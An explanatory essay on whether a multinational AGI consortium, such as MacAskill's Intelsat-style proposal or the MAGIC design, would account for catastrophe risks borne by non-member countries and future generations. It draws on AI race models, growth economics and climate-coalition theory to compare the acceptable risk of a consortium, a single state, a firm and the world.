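# Would an International AI Consortium Weigh the Risks It Imposes on Outsiders and Future Generations?

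## What is an international AI consortium, and who would be left outside?

An international AI consortium is a proposed project in which several governments would jointly own and oversee the building of the most advanced AI, with no serious rival anywhere. No such body exists. Competing private companies, most of them American or Chinese, build the leading systems today. Proposals for a consortium usually concern artificial general intelligence, or AGI. Definitions of AGI vary, and the philosopher William MacAskill sets a high bar in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026). He defines it as AI that can do essentially all the economically useful work that people do, and more cheaply.

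The case for a consortium starts from the race between developers. A company that stops for six months to test its system falls behind one that doesn't, so each has a reason to cut testing short. A developer without rivals wouldn't have that reason. MacAskill wants at least a temporary monopoly on AGI, largely because it would give the developer room to slow down during an "intelligence explosion", a period in which AI systems rapidly speed up AI research itself. He thinks that even the ability to pause for a few months could be hugely valuable. A monopolist could also hold back the most dangerous military uses while continuing with others, and would find it easier to protect the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained system, from being copied by a thief.

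A consortium would also let several countries pool their money, chips and researchers, including safety researchers, in one project. Each country would act as a check on the others, so that no single state controlled a technology more capable than any human institution. MacAskill tentatively calls the idea feasible and desirable. But a consortium might decide slowly and badly, and it would concentrate much more power in one place than well-regulated private firms would.

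### Two designs

In the more sweeping of the two main designs, *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposes a single institution with the sole right to develop advanced AI. States that signed its treaty would forbid everyone else to train a model with more than a fixed amount of computation. The paper suggests a limit of 10<sup>24</sup> floating-point operations, or individual arithmetic steps. Cloud-computing companies would block larger training runs. Over time, the signatories would also track advanced chips and withhold them, along with the machines for making them, from countries that stayed out. The proposal goes this far because a system could gain dangerous abilities while it is still in training, so inspecting it afterward may be too late.

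The institution's researchers would first try to build provably safe models that are as capable as existing ones, and only then move slowly to more capable ones. Early products would be narrow scientific tools, for example in medicine. General-purpose systems would follow once the institution judged its work safe enough. If it could not prove a system safe, it would stop building and wait for new evidence. Hausenloy and colleagues concede that safety research would probably progress faster across many independent groups than in one institution.

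MAGIC would let every nation sign and would share its benefits equitably among signatories, so in principle it might leave almost nobody outside. But its designers expect security concerns to limit participation, and they suggest broad participation in the ban on rival projects and narrow participation in the most sensitive research. They do not address whether states would agree to any of this.

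MacAskill's version, "Intelsat for AGI", is much more specific, though he warns that it is "almost certainly off-base in the specifics". It is unfinished, and he does not currently plan to develop it further. It is named after the organisation that built the first global communications satellite system, whose history MacAskill and Rose Hadshar tell in Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025). The United States, several European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia set up Intelsat in 1964, bought the technology from private contractors, and had satellites covering every continent by 1969. The US government preferred the speed of negotiating with a small group, and expected developing countries to accept its terms afterwards. Intelsat is good evidence that states can jointly own a strategically important technology, but weaker evidence about how they would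 handle danger to other people, because a failed satellite mostly cost its owners money.

Nine countries would found the AGI project. Five are the members of the Five Eyes intelligence-sharing alliance: the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. The other four would be the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, included because the world's supply of advanced chips depends on their firms. Taiwan matters at least as much to that supply, but it would not be a founder because its absence makes China more likely to join later. The project would hire one or more existing AI companies to develop the AGI and would pay for training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than would otherwise happen. Half of its data centres would be in the United States, and all the founders would have kill switches.

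Other governments could buy membership later, and so could large companies, though without votes. A country that chose not to join could still be "in good standing" if it did not launch cyberattacks on members or train large models without permission. It would then get cheap but restricted access to the project's systems, the right to trade in AI products, a promise that nobody would use AI to violate its sovereignty, and a small share of the equity. Countries not in good standing would get none of these benefits and could not take part in any AI-related trade.

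### Nine founders and everyone else

The United Nations estimates the world's population in 2025 at about 8.2 billion, including 347 million people in the United States, 123 million in Japan, 84 million in Germany, 70 million in the United Kingdom, 52 million in South Korea, 40 million in Canada, 27 million in Australia, 18 million in the Netherlands and 5 million in New Zealand. Together, these nine founding states have about 766 million people, a little over 9% of humanity. The table shows their populations alongside the division of equity in the 2026 proposal.

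| | Share of the world's people | Share of equity |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 4% | 52% |
| The other eight founders | 5% | 15% |
| All other countries, if in good standing | 91% | 10% |
| Offered for sale to later members | – | 23% |

Half of the reserved 10% would be divided equally among countries and half in proportion to population. India, with more than four times as many people as the United States, would receive about 1% of the equity under this formula. If governments outside the founding group outbid the companies for every available share, they would hold a third of the project on behalf of nine-tenths of the world. Owning a little equity also does not mean having a say in decisions. Forethought's draft treaty lists influence over decisions among the benefits of membership, but not among the benefits of good standing.

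MacAskill acknowledges that the founding group is "unrepresentative and unjust to most of the world's population", but he accepts it because he thinks it may be the only feasible route to meaningful international control. He sees American domination as the obvious alternative, and thinks it would leave other countries with even less influence. This is a serious defence of the design as a political bargain, but it leaves open how the nine would treat a danger they share with more than seven billion other people.

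Here, "members" means the states that own and govern a consortium, together with their residents, and "outsiders" means all other living people. Future generations belong to neither group. India could negotiate for a larger share or apply to join, but people who are not yet born can do neither, and they could not take part even in a version of MAGIC that every country had signed.

### A bonfire in a row of houses

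Suppose a family in a row of twenty houses burns its garden waste instead of paying £100 to have it taken away, and smoke drifts into the neighbours' kitchens. Economists call the smoke an *externality*, a cost or benefit of a decision that falls on people whom the decision-maker does not take into account. The family would *internalize* that cost if it minded smoke in the neighbours' kitchens exactly as much as smoke in its own.

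A small bonfire produces smoke at worst, but once it grows above a certain height, its sparks start to reach the roofs, and a gust of wind could burn down the whole row of houses. That height corresponds to a *danger threshold* in AI, a level of capability beyond which further development carries a substantial chance of catastrophe.

Nobody is competing with the family to build the biggest fire, and its own house would burn with the others, so it has good reason to be careful, up to a point. Leaving the smoke aside, suppose each house is worth £300,000. If the family counts only its own house, lighting the fire is worthwhile as long as the chance of losing the row is below 1 in 3,000. If it counts all twenty houses, the chance has to be below 1 in 60,000. These are the *acceptable risk* for the family and for the street, meaning the highest probability of disaster at which each would still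 go ahead. Even with no competition and no malice, the family would light a fire that had a 1 in 10,000 chance of burning down the row, and the street would forbid it.

The size of the gap depends on who benefits from the fire. In this example, the neighbours bear 95% of the danger and get nothing in return. If the fire also disposed of their waste, the gap would be smaller. This is one reason why how a consortium divides its benefits matters for safety as well as for fairness.

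An AI consortium without rivals could still take more risk than the world as a whole would accept, because it would have plenty of other reasons to press on. Its members would want the medicines and the economic growth, and the investors among them would want a return. MacAskill expects his project to build superintelligence eventually. He acknowledges that larger training runs would bring AGI sooner, but would gladly accept that in exchange for more control over the process. Advocates of a consortium mostly write as if the danger came from the race, and some formal models of AI competition make the same assumption.

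Neither design sets a maximum acceptable chance of catastrophe. MAGIC's rule is stricter because it requires proof of safety before each step, but it is a statement of intent, and the proposal does not explain what would make member governments follow it once a valuable system was nearly ready. The Intelsat-style treaty calls for extensive testing to minimise the risk of losing control of the AI. Its actual limits would come from a "responsible scaling policy", a set of rules tying further development to safety measures. Holders of two-thirds of the votes would have to approve the policy, and people outside the consortium would be exposed to whatever level of risk those voters chose.

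### Where politics stands in late 2026

The plans now before governments would set rules for AI developers, and none would create a joint laboratory. In September, at the opening of the UN General Assembly, Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, and Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, published an appeal about "frontier" models, the most capable AI systems at a given time. *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) asks companies to accept mandatory testing before release. It also asks UN member states to explore a new institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene governments when AI crosses a capability threshold. Leaders and ministers from twenty countries signed, as did the president of the European Commission. The countries included four of MacAskill's nine founders (Australia, Canada, Germany and the Netherlands),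 as well as Kenya and South Africa.

Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, replied to Støre's invitation within ten minutes, according to the *Wall Street Journal* article *The Group Chat Where World Leaders Are Racing to Create AI Controls* (Zeff, Hinshaw and Parkinson, 2026). Carney has also proposed a global "technology stability" body to help set norms and constraints. The leaders who spoke to the newspaper described the United States as reluctant to face the risks of a technology that is lifting its stock market.

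President Trump went further the next day and rejected any international scheme to govern AI (Aguirre, 2026, *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race*). His own agreement with technology executives that month focused on self-regulation, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026). His position nearly rules out, for now, a design that gives the United States 52% of the equity. There are a few signs of movement on the American side. After a meeting of leaders and AI companies in June, a senior OpenAI official described growing support for an American-led forum of democracies to work on safety standards (Axios, 2026, *Trump and AI CEOs discuss global AI rules*). By September the heads of several leading laboratories backed the idea of slowing development until safety work could catch up, though most had offered no details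 (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *Can the United Nations Help Slow the AI Race?*).

Other governments have continued without the United States. On 9 November, Canada, France, Norway, Finland, the Netherlands and Bahrain joined ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, in promising a common framework for evaluating frontier models (Prime Minister of Canada, *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security*, 2026). Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants to use Britain's 2027 G20 presidency to agree a "Manchester Compact". *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), from the UK Prime Minister's Office, describes its four guardrails: people would be able to tell when an AI system was going wrong and step in; developers would be open about risks and report incidents quickly; independent experts could check developers' work; and AI would serve science and medicine and be kept from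 bad actors.

Countries far from the frontier have begun to make their own demands. At a summit in Barbados on 23 November, the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, asked member states to develop a multilateral framework for AI risks within a year. His host, Prime Minister Mia Mottley, wanted all countries to have the chance to develop and test AI as well as use it, and to decide for themselves how to do so, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). A consortium of either design would offer Barbados some use of AI but require it to give up building advanced models of its own.

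## What do racing models assume about a developer with no rival?

Much of the mathematical work on AI races builds on a short report, *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013). It models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI and calculates how much safety each would give up to win. In this model, a team with no rival would give up none. That result depends on assumptions that do little harm in a study of races but matter a great deal if the race is over and a single developer has to decide how much danger to accept.

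### Skimping to get ahead

Each team has a capability, c, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, μ. The team then picks a level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). Safety lowers the team's score, which is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds its AI. The AI works with probability s, in which case the winner gets 1 and every other team gets 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. Otherwise there is a disaster, and every team gets 0. At e = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 it regards a rival's success as no better than a disaster.

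If no team knows its own capability or the others', all n teams choose the same safety level, s, and each wins with probability 1/n. A team that trims its safety by a small ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning rather than losing is worth s × e to it, so it gains εse/μ. But it would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in that case trimming makes disaster more likely by ε, so its expected loss is ε/n. Teams stop trimming when the gain equals the loss, at s = μ/(en), or at total safety if this value is above 1. The probability of disaster is 1 − μ/(en), or zero at total safety.

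With μ = 1 and e = 1, two teams each choose a safety level of one half, and the risk of disaster is 50%. With five teams, each chooses one fifth, and the risk is 80%. Reducing the enmity between teams to e = 0.5 lowers the risk to 60% for five teams and to zero for two. Surprisingly, the risk is higher when teams know their own capabilities. At the original settings, it rises from 50% to 67% for two teams. Armstrong and colleagues suggest building trust between groups and encouraging them to merge into joint projects, and a consortium without rivals would be the fullest form of such a merger.

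### Nobody left to outrun

The race formula does not cover a single team, because it includes the chance of overtaking a rival, but the team's best choice follows from the payoffs. A lone team wins whatever its score. It gets 1 with probability s, its safety level, and 0 otherwise, so its expected payoff is s and its best choice is s = 1. Cutting safety would make a disaster more likely without improving its chance of winning.

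It is correct that a developer with no rival would choose complete safety in the model, but this follows easily from the model's assumptions. Complete safety is always available, and its only disadvantage is a worse position in the race. Each team chooses once and the model leaves out time, so a team that spent fifty years on precautions would lose nothing from the delay itself. The model also assigns payoffs only to the competing teams, leaving out bystanders. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) notes that the payoff of 0 means a disaster hurts all the teams equally.

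Under these assumptions, a lone developer gives up nothing by being safe, so it would choose total safety whether it cared only about itself or equally about all eight billion people. The model is therefore good evidence that a rival can make a developer reckless, but it is no evidence that a consortium would take outsiders' losses into account.

Later models mostly change how the competition works and still count the same people's interests. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck, so the state with the higher score will probably win but might not. The more luck matters, the less a state gains by cutting corners on safety. If effort makes no difference to who wins, both states choose maximum safety for the same reason the lone team does.

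In the main version of that model, a disaster is equally bad for every state. One extension lets states differ in how bad a disaster is for them, on the assumption that democracies are more averse to casualties. In another, the overall risk depends on the loser's precautions as well as the winner's. Each state then takes fewer precautions because part of the benefit goes to its rival. If enmity is at its maximum and neither state knows its own capability, sharing the burden of safety equally can halve the level of safety that both choose. This externality affects only the two competitors. Emery-Xu and colleagues mention a "neutral third party" only as an observer estimating the danger.

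*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe 2022), a preliminary draft, begins with the point that technology races endanger neutral countries too. In its model, two states can each wait and learn, moving through three levels of knowledge, and at the top level a state can use the technology with no risk of disaster. A disaster is a loss of 1 for each state, losing the race is a somewhat smaller loss, and the timing of the outcome makes no difference. A state with no rival could therefore wait for the third level without losing anything, so the lone developer is perfectly safe in this model too.

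One of the draft's three extensions covers technologies that mainly hurt the state deploying them, such as the American military aircraft of the Second World War, whose accidents on American soil killed more than 15,000 people. None of the extensions covers technologies that mainly hurt a country outside the race. Third countries appear in the discussion as possible helpers of the leader or the laggard, but the payoffs do not include their losses.

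### When a disaster would strike both racers

In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (revised May 2026), Tan (2025) asks when a developer would launch an AGI, rather than how safe the developer would make it. Two states are racing. The AGI is worth V and costs I to launch. The probability that it is safe, π, rises with the time spent on safety research. If it is unsafe, each state loses D.

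Suppose the winner takes everything. The state that launches can expect πV − (1 − π)D − I. The other state gets nothing if the AGI works and suffers the same disaster if it doesn't, so it can expect −(1 − π)D. Each state compares launching with letting its rival launch, and the expected disaster, (1 − π)D, cancels out because it is the same either way. A racer will therefore launch as soon as πV exceeds I, however large D is.

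Suppose, for example, that a launch costs $9 billion, the AGI has a 90% chance of being safe, and a disaster would cost each state $900 billion.

| Who decides | Launches once V exceeds | In this example |
|---|---|---|
| A racer afraid of coming second | I/π | $10 billion |
| A developer weighing its own loss | [I + (1 − π)D]/π | $110 billion |
| A planner weighing both states' losses | [I + 2(1 − π)D]/π | $210 billion |

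Tan calls the range between $10 billion and $110 billion the "suicide region", because a racer launches there even though it expects to end up worse off than if nobody had launched. If the disaster were twice as costly, the region would run from $10 billion to $210 billion. A racer has a stronger incentive to launch if it believes its own system is safer than its rival's. In this example, a state that gave its own system a 90% chance of being safe and its rival's only 80% would rush to launch even an AGI worth nothing.

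The cancellation depends on the strong assumption that if one state holds back, the other launches at the same moment with an equally risky system, so restraint saves nobody. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, reach a more hopeful result by letting each of two states choose between a pause and a race that carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. If the catastrophe is bad enough, pausing becomes the self-interested choice. Tan would reply that this describes the position before a race begins, and that afterwards each side has to take the other's acceleration as given. They disagree about whether a rival would respond to restraint, which neither model can settle. Roussel and colleagues also write of harm to "present and future generations", but their calculations count the catastrophe as a cost only to the two states.

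Tan briefly considers a leader that can verify that no rival is close. Such a leader could stop worrying about coming second and go back to its own cost-benefit test, which in the example means waiting until the AGI is worth $110 billion instead of $10 billion. This large improvement supports part of the case for a consortium. But the prediction is less comforting than the 2013 model's, because the lone developer still launches too early. The planner, who counts the loss of 2D, would wait until the AGI is worth $210 billion.

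Even this planner counts only the two players. Suppose eighteen other countries would each lose $900 billion in the same disaster and gain nothing from the AGI. A planner who counted all twenty would wait until the AGI was worth $2,010 billion, while the lone developer would still wait only until it was worth $110 billion.

Tan proposes liability as one remedy. Before launching, a developer would have to post collateral, in escrow or through a catastrophe bond (a security that pays out when a specified event occurs), and would forfeit it if it launched without independent safety certification. The penalty has to come before any disaster, since nobody would be left to collect it after an extinction. To bring a racer up to the planner's threshold, the liability must equal 2D, twice the cost of global ruin, or $1,800 billion in the example. Tan concedes that no company or state could post that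 much, but argues that smaller sums would still help, above all against disasters that people would survive.

The scheme doesn't quite match the equations, in which the developer pays only if the AGI turns out to be unsafe. Under the scheme, it pays for an uncertified launch even if nothing goes wrong. The 2D figure is also specific to a race. A lone developer already takes its own D into account, so in a world of two states it would need to be liable only for the other state's D.

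The paper's other remedy is a windfall clause, an agreement to share the profits of AGI. If the runner-up receives a large enough share, racing to avoid second place is no longer worthwhile. In the example, a share of about 48% would make both racers wait until $210 billion. Tan doesn't apply this to a developer with no rival, but the same payoffs imply that sharing can make such a developer more careful too. A lone developer that had to give 48% of the AGI's value to the other state would also wait until $210 billion, because it would keep 52% of the gains and bear 52% of the combined costs.

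### When safety has a price

None of these models requires a developer to spend money on safety, but *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) does. Its players buy computing power and divide it between making the AI perform better and making it safer. Each player counts only its own loss from a disaster. Small subsidies to one player can make a disaster more likely, but a large enough subsidy puts that player so far ahead that it can focus on safety. As that player's price of computing power falls towards zero, so does the chance of a disaster.

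This is the closest any of these models comes to a subsidised sole developer. Safety is near-perfect only when computing, and therefore safety, is almost free, so the result is less encouraging for a consortium than it looks. At an ordinary price, the developer would stop buying safety once the next unit cost more than it saved the developer itself.

A simplified version of the model, with a single developer and a fixed level of performance, illustrates how much counting outsiders' losses could change spending on safety. Suppose each unit of computing spent on safety adds one to the odds of avoiding disaster, so that nine units give odds of 9 to 1. Each unit costs 2% of the prize, and in a disaster the developer would lose the prize and as much again. The developer would buy nine units and leave a 10% risk, because a tenth unit would lower the risk only to about 9.1%. That reduction is worth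 1.8% of the prize to the developer, less than the unit costs. If outsiders would also lose six times the value of the prize, and the developer counted their loss, it would buy nineteen units and halve the risk to 5%.

That shortfall does not depend on rivalry. In *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, Tsoy (2026) finds a similar one in an ordinary market where a single language model provider supplies several competing firms. The provider may spend too little on safety because it isn't fully paid for the benefits. Tsoy considers harms such as misinformation and toxic output, so the result is only an analogy for catastrophic risk, but the incentive is the same.

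Waiting can also reduce a developer's profits. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that choose how fast to advance while safety research steadily raises the danger threshold. A firm that passes the threshold exposes both to a continuing risk of a disaster that would end their profits. If the risk is high enough, self-interest alone can hold the firms back. If it is low, both earn more by racing than by staying within the threshold together, so they would race even if they trusted each other completely.

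The same reasoning applies to a firm with no rival. Suppose its profits would grow by 4% a year at full speed and by 2% a year if it kept to the threshold, and that going past the threshold carries a constant yearly risk of disaster. Because the firm counts only the loss of its own future profits, it would go at full speed whenever that risk was below 2% a year, even though a 2% yearly risk adds up to roughly an even chance of disaster within 35 years. Fudenberg and Koh note that firms would find it easier to hold back if they took into account any of the losses to the rest of society.

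## When does leaving people out of the calculation raise the risk a consortium accepts?

A developer with no rival can take its time, but it must eventually decide whether a system is safe enough to launch. In the simplest version of that decision, it launches now or never. The people whose interests it counts gain B if all goes well and lose L in a catastrophe, both compared with never launching.

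If the probability of catastrophe is p, the launch is worth (1 − p)B − pL to those people on average. This is positive only when p is below B/(B + L), so that fraction is the developer's acceptable risk. For the family with the bonfire, B was £100 and L was £300,000, which gives the limit of 1 in 3,000.

### The ratio of gain to loss

Suppose, for illustration, that a consortium's members would gain 10 from a successful launch and lose 90 in a catastrophe. Their maximum acceptable risk is 10/100, or 10%. Outsiders would also gain 10 in total but would lose 910, which is 91% of the total loss. That is also their share of the world's population if the members are MacAskill's nine founders. The world would gain 20 or lose 1,000, so its maximum acceptable risk is 20/1,020, or about 2%.

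If the actual risk is 5%, then on average the members gain 5 and outsiders lose 36. The consortium would launch, although humanity as a whole would lose 31 on average.

Leaving out a large number of people doesn't create this gap by itself. If outsiders stood to gain about 101 instead of 10, their ratio of gain to loss would be one to nine, the same as the members'. The world's acceptable risk would then also be 10%, and a consortium that considered only its own members would make the right decision for everyone. If outsiders stood to gain 250, the world's acceptable risk would be about 21%. The consortium would then be too cautious, and would turn down a launch with a 15% risk even though humanity as a whole had reason to want it.

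Ignoring outsiders makes a consortium take too much risk only if outsiders have a lower ratio of gain to loss than members do. This could happen because outsiders receive little of the benefit, or because they would suffer more, for example in a disaster that spared the members.

An uncomfortable result of adding everyone's gains and losses together is that one person's profit can make up for another person's death. Someone who would get nothing from AI could reasonably object even to a 2% risk, however much other people stood to gain.

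### Why population can cancel out

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the Stanford economist Charles Jones reaches a similar result from the theory of economic growth. He asks how long a society should run an AI that makes everyone richer but might kill everyone. Each year of use raises consumption per person by g and carries a probability δ of human extinction. Jones sets g at 10%, about five times the average American growth rate over the past 150 years. When the society switches the AI off, growth stops and people keep the standard of living they have reached.

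To compare the two, Jones expresses the value of a year of life as a multiple, v, of a person's annual consumption. He starts from the value of a statistical life, the sum a government will spend to prevent one expected death, which is around $10 million in the United States. A typical 40-year-old has 40 years left, so each year is worth $250,000. Average consumption is $40,000 a year, so v is about 6.

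Another year of AI is worth having as long as δ × v is no more than g. With g at 10% and v at 6, the society should tolerate a yearly extinction risk (δ) of up to 10%/6, or about 1.67%.

This rule does not depend on the number of people. With N people, the extra growth is worth N times as much, but extinction is also N times as bad, so N cancels. A consortium that counted only its own members would therefore stop at the same point as a planner who counted all of humanity, provided that everyone had the same income and shared equally in the growth. Under those conditions, giving outsiders a vote would not make them safer.

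It might not protect anyone very well, though. As people get richer, a year of life becomes more valuable to them compared with further growth, so v rises and they eventually stop. How soon they stop depends on γ, a number that describes how quickly extra consumption loses its appeal. At γ = 1, which economists call log utility, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of wellbeing. At γ = 2 or more, wellbeing has a ceiling that even infinite wealth cannot raise. Jones gives these results for a yearly risk of 1%:

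| γ | Years of use | Consumption multiplied by | Total risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 | 2% |

At a yearly risk of 2%, the society would not switch the AI on at all, whatever its value of γ. Jones says he made up the yearly risks, so the table is useful mainly for showing how sensitive the answer is. The table also leaves out any growth that would happen without AI, but B should include only the extra growth from AI. *‘The AI Dilemma’: An Extension* (Houlden, 2024) adds ordinary growth of 2% a year, and in one case the best period of use falls from 37 years to 15.

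Jones also considers a single decision to launch, with all the extinction risk arriving at once. The acceptable risk is then 1 − U<sub>0</sub>/U<sub>AI</sub>, where U<sub>0</sub> is welfare without AI and U<sub>AI</sub> is welfare with it. This equals B/(B + L), where the gain B is U<sub>AI</sub> − U<sub>0</sub>. The loss L is U<sub>0</sub> because Jones sets the value of being dead at zero. With 10% growth, the acceptable risk is 35% when γ is close to 1, 4.9% when it is 2 and 1.9% when it is 3.

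More money hardly changes the two lower figures. At γ = 2, even infinite consumption raises the acceptable risk only from 4.9% to 7.1%. But if AI also halves the death rate, so that people live 200 years on average instead of 100, the acceptable risk rises to 29%, because longer lives don't lose their appeal the way extra consumption does.

This suggests that access to medicine could matter more to outsiders than a share of the profits. Suppose members, a tenth of the population, would get both the growth and the longer lives, while everyone else would get only the growth. At γ = 2, members would accept up to a 29% risk of extinction, and outsiders up to 4.9%. If everyone starts out equally well off, the limit for the world as a whole is about 8%. A consortium that kept its medicines to itself would accept more than three times that risk, even though it shared the growth equally and would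 die with everyone else.

### Growth for a tenth of humanity

Now suppose only a tenth of the world's people share in the growth, but everyone shares the risk. If incomes start out equal, a planner who counts everyone values 10% growth for a tenth of the population the same as 1% growth for all. Dividing that 1% by 6 gives a tolerable yearly risk of 0.17%. The tenth who benefit would still tolerate 1.67% if they counted only themselves.

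At a yearly risk of 1%, the planner would never switch the AI on. If γ were 2, the tenth would run it for 4.5 years, which would expose everyone to a 4% chance of extinction. If γ were 1, they would run it for 40 years, and the chance of extinction would be one in three.

Sharing the gains could close this gap even if the consortium's motives stayed the same. At the same 1% yearly risk, the planner would agree to start if at least 60% of the world's people shared fully in the growth. The planner would also agree if members had growth of 10% a year and the other nine-tenths of people had about 5.6%. Neither arrangement would make the launch safer, but outsiders would get something in return for the danger.

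Poorer outsiders might even want to accept more risk than the members. Jones points out that people with low consumption have more to gain from growth, so they would be more willing to risk their lives for a much higher standard of living. With log utility, a person who consumes a tenth as much as the average American has a v of about 3.7 and would tolerate a yearly risk of 2.7%. With γ = 2, someone who consumes half as much as the average American has a v of 2.5 and would tolerate 4%. If such people shared fully in the growth, a consortium of rich countries that ignored them would probably be too careful.

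At γ = 2, the formula gives a negative v for someone on a tenth of American consumption, which would mean that person's life is worse than death. That is absurd, so the formula can't be used for incomes that low, and these figures need some caution.

The willingness to accept risk also depends entirely on receiving a share of the benefits. A country that was not in good standing under MacAskill's proposal would have a B close to zero, so its acceptable risk would also be close to zero, whether it was rich or poor. Members could not fairly cite such a country's poverty as a reason to risk its people's lives.

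### What coalition theory predicts

Economists have studied for decades how a group of countries behaves when its decisions affect everyone else. Much of this work concerns environmental treaties. In *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, one of the starting points for this work, Barrett (1994) concludes that a treaty achieves little when many countries share the resource and no outside authority can enforce the treaty.

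The FAO, the United Nations' food and agriculture agency, works through an example of Barrett's in which ten identical countries share a pollution problem. Each unit of pollution a country removes is worth 10 to each of the ten, and each further unit costs more to remove. The treaty's members choose how much pollution to remove to maximise their joint payoff, and give no weight to countries outside the treaty.

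| | Removed by each member | Net benefit to the world |
|---|---|---|
| No treaty | – (each country removes 40) | 38,000 |
| Three members | 120 | 57,200 |
| All ten | 400 | 200,000 |

A country acting alone counts only its own benefit and removes 40 units of pollution. In a treaty of three, each member counts the benefits to all three and removes 120 units, while the seven outsiders still remove 40 each. The treaty can't grow beyond three members, because a fourth country would earn 5,600 by joining but 6,200 by staying out and still benefiting from the cleaner air.

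Pollution control resembles spending on AI safety more than it resembles the decision to launch. The number of people cancels out of Jones's rule because the gains and losses both grow with the population. It doesn't cancel for a safety test, which costs the same whether it protects five million people or eight billion. Even a consortium whose acceptable risk matched the world's would therefore spend too little on safety, like the simplified developer in the previous section, which bought nine units of safety instead of nineteen. A consortium of nine founders would count 9% of the world's people, compared with 4% for the United States alone. This is an improvement, but it still leaves most of each test's benefit out of the calculation.

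Barrett's model assumes that members care only about their joint payoff; he did not observe this. The model also concerns a benefit that nobody can withhold from outsiders, so countries would rather stay out. An AI consortium could withhold much of what AI produces, so countries might instead be eager to join.

Solar geoengineering is closer to that situation. It would cool the planet by keeping reflective particles in the upper atmosphere, at a low direct cost, and all countries would live with whatever temperature the operators chose. Ricke, Caldeira and Moreno-Cruz (2013), in *Strategic incentives for climate geoengineering coalitions to exclude broad participation*, used climate-model results to set up a "global thermostat setting game". They assumed that harmed world powers would stop a small country acting alone, so a coalition needed at least half of the world's population or GDP to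 be powerful enough to go ahead. Each coalition then chose the amount of cooling that suited its own members.

Ricke and colleagues found that countries had an incentive to form the smallest coalition still powerful enough to carry out geoengineering, because each extra member would pull the target temperature towards its own preference. Outsiders would want to join for the same reason, according to *Geoengineering by coalition* (2013), a summary from the Carnegie Institution for Science, where two of the researchers worked. Caldeira concluded that keeping such coalitions open should be a central goal.

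Pezzoli, Emmerling and Tavoni (2023), in *SRM on the table*, later tested the incentive to exclude in a larger model, in which 17 regions also decided how far to cut their emissions. They found 1,853 coalitions that held more than half of the world's GDP but would lose that majority if any member left. They then added outsiders to these coalitions one at a time, in 16,362 further runs of the model. In every coalition, at least one member had a reason to refuse newcomers. The coalitions also relied mostly on geoengineering, which exposed the whole world to its uncertain side effects.

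Leaving countries out may do only modest harm, however. In *Turning the Global Thermostat*, Rickels, Quaas and colleagues (2018) note that members gained little from exclusivity in the 2013 study because it treated today's climate as every country's ideal, which made their preferences similar. Their team, which includes Ricke and Moreno-Cruz, instead estimated which climate would be best for each country's economy. They also let any country join, and concluded that a coalition would probably settle close to the level that was best for the world's total GDP.

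Their results show that leaving a country out can push the decision either way. If Canada stayed out of a global agreement, the remaining countries would choose more cooling, because they could ignore the harm to Canada, which is already cold. If India stayed out, they would choose less cooling. Canada resembles an outsider that would share the dangers of AI but few of its benefits, while India resembles one that would benefit enough to want a faster launch.

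A small group can therefore do well if its members resemble the people it leaves out. Andreoni, Chiani and colleagues, in *Identifying stable and effective solar geoengineering coalitions*, modelled 1,833 scenarios, mostly with coalitions of no more than four countries. In their preliminary results, some small coalitions that included countries from the Global South came close to the best outcome for the world. The nine founders of MacAskill's consortium are all rich, and most are close American allies, so adding a tenth similar country would change their joint decision much less than adding India or Kenya.

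Outsiders also have more power over the climate than they would have over a consortium. Finus and Furini (2022) study a climate agreement whose non-members could start geoengineering on their own, and they identify conditions under which this threat holds a large agreement together. A consortium without serious rivals by definition faces no such threat, and the great powers most able to object to its decisions might well be its owners.

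### A consortium, a state and a firm

A state that built advanced AI alone would consider fewer people's interests than a consortium would, and would probably keep more of the gains. We can estimate the effect on acceptable risk with some crude assumptions. Suppose again that the world would gain 20 from a launch or lose 1,000, and that the losses would be divided in proportion to population. In the middle column of the table, all the gains go to the owners in proportion to their equity. In the last column, half the gains go to the owners and half reach everyone in the world equally, for example as better medicine.

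| Whose gains and losses count | Acceptable risk if owners get all the gains | If half the gains reach everyone |
|---|---|---|
| United States, as sole owner | 32% | 20% |
| United States, with 52% of a consortium | 20% | 12% |
| All nine founders, with 67% | 13% | 8% |
| The other eight founders, with 15% | 6% | 4% |
| Whole world | 2% | 2% |

On these assumptions, a consortium accepts a risk of up to 13%, which is less than half what the United States would accept alone but several times what the world would. The other eight founders are considerably more cautious than the United States because they have more people and much less equity. If the United States and the other eight as a group each had a veto, the limit would fall to about 6%, even though none of the eight had considered outsiders. If the United States could outvote its partners, the limit would rise to 20%, roughly a third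 of the way back to the limit for a national project.

A firm counts even fewer people. Suppose a company worth $1 trillion expects a successful launch to add $2 trillion to its value, and a catastrophe to wipe it out. If it considers only its shareholders' money, it would accept up to a 2/(2 + 1), or 67%, chance of catastrophe. Its executives would presumably refuse those odds if their own lives were at stake, but they might accept them if the likely victims lived elsewhere.

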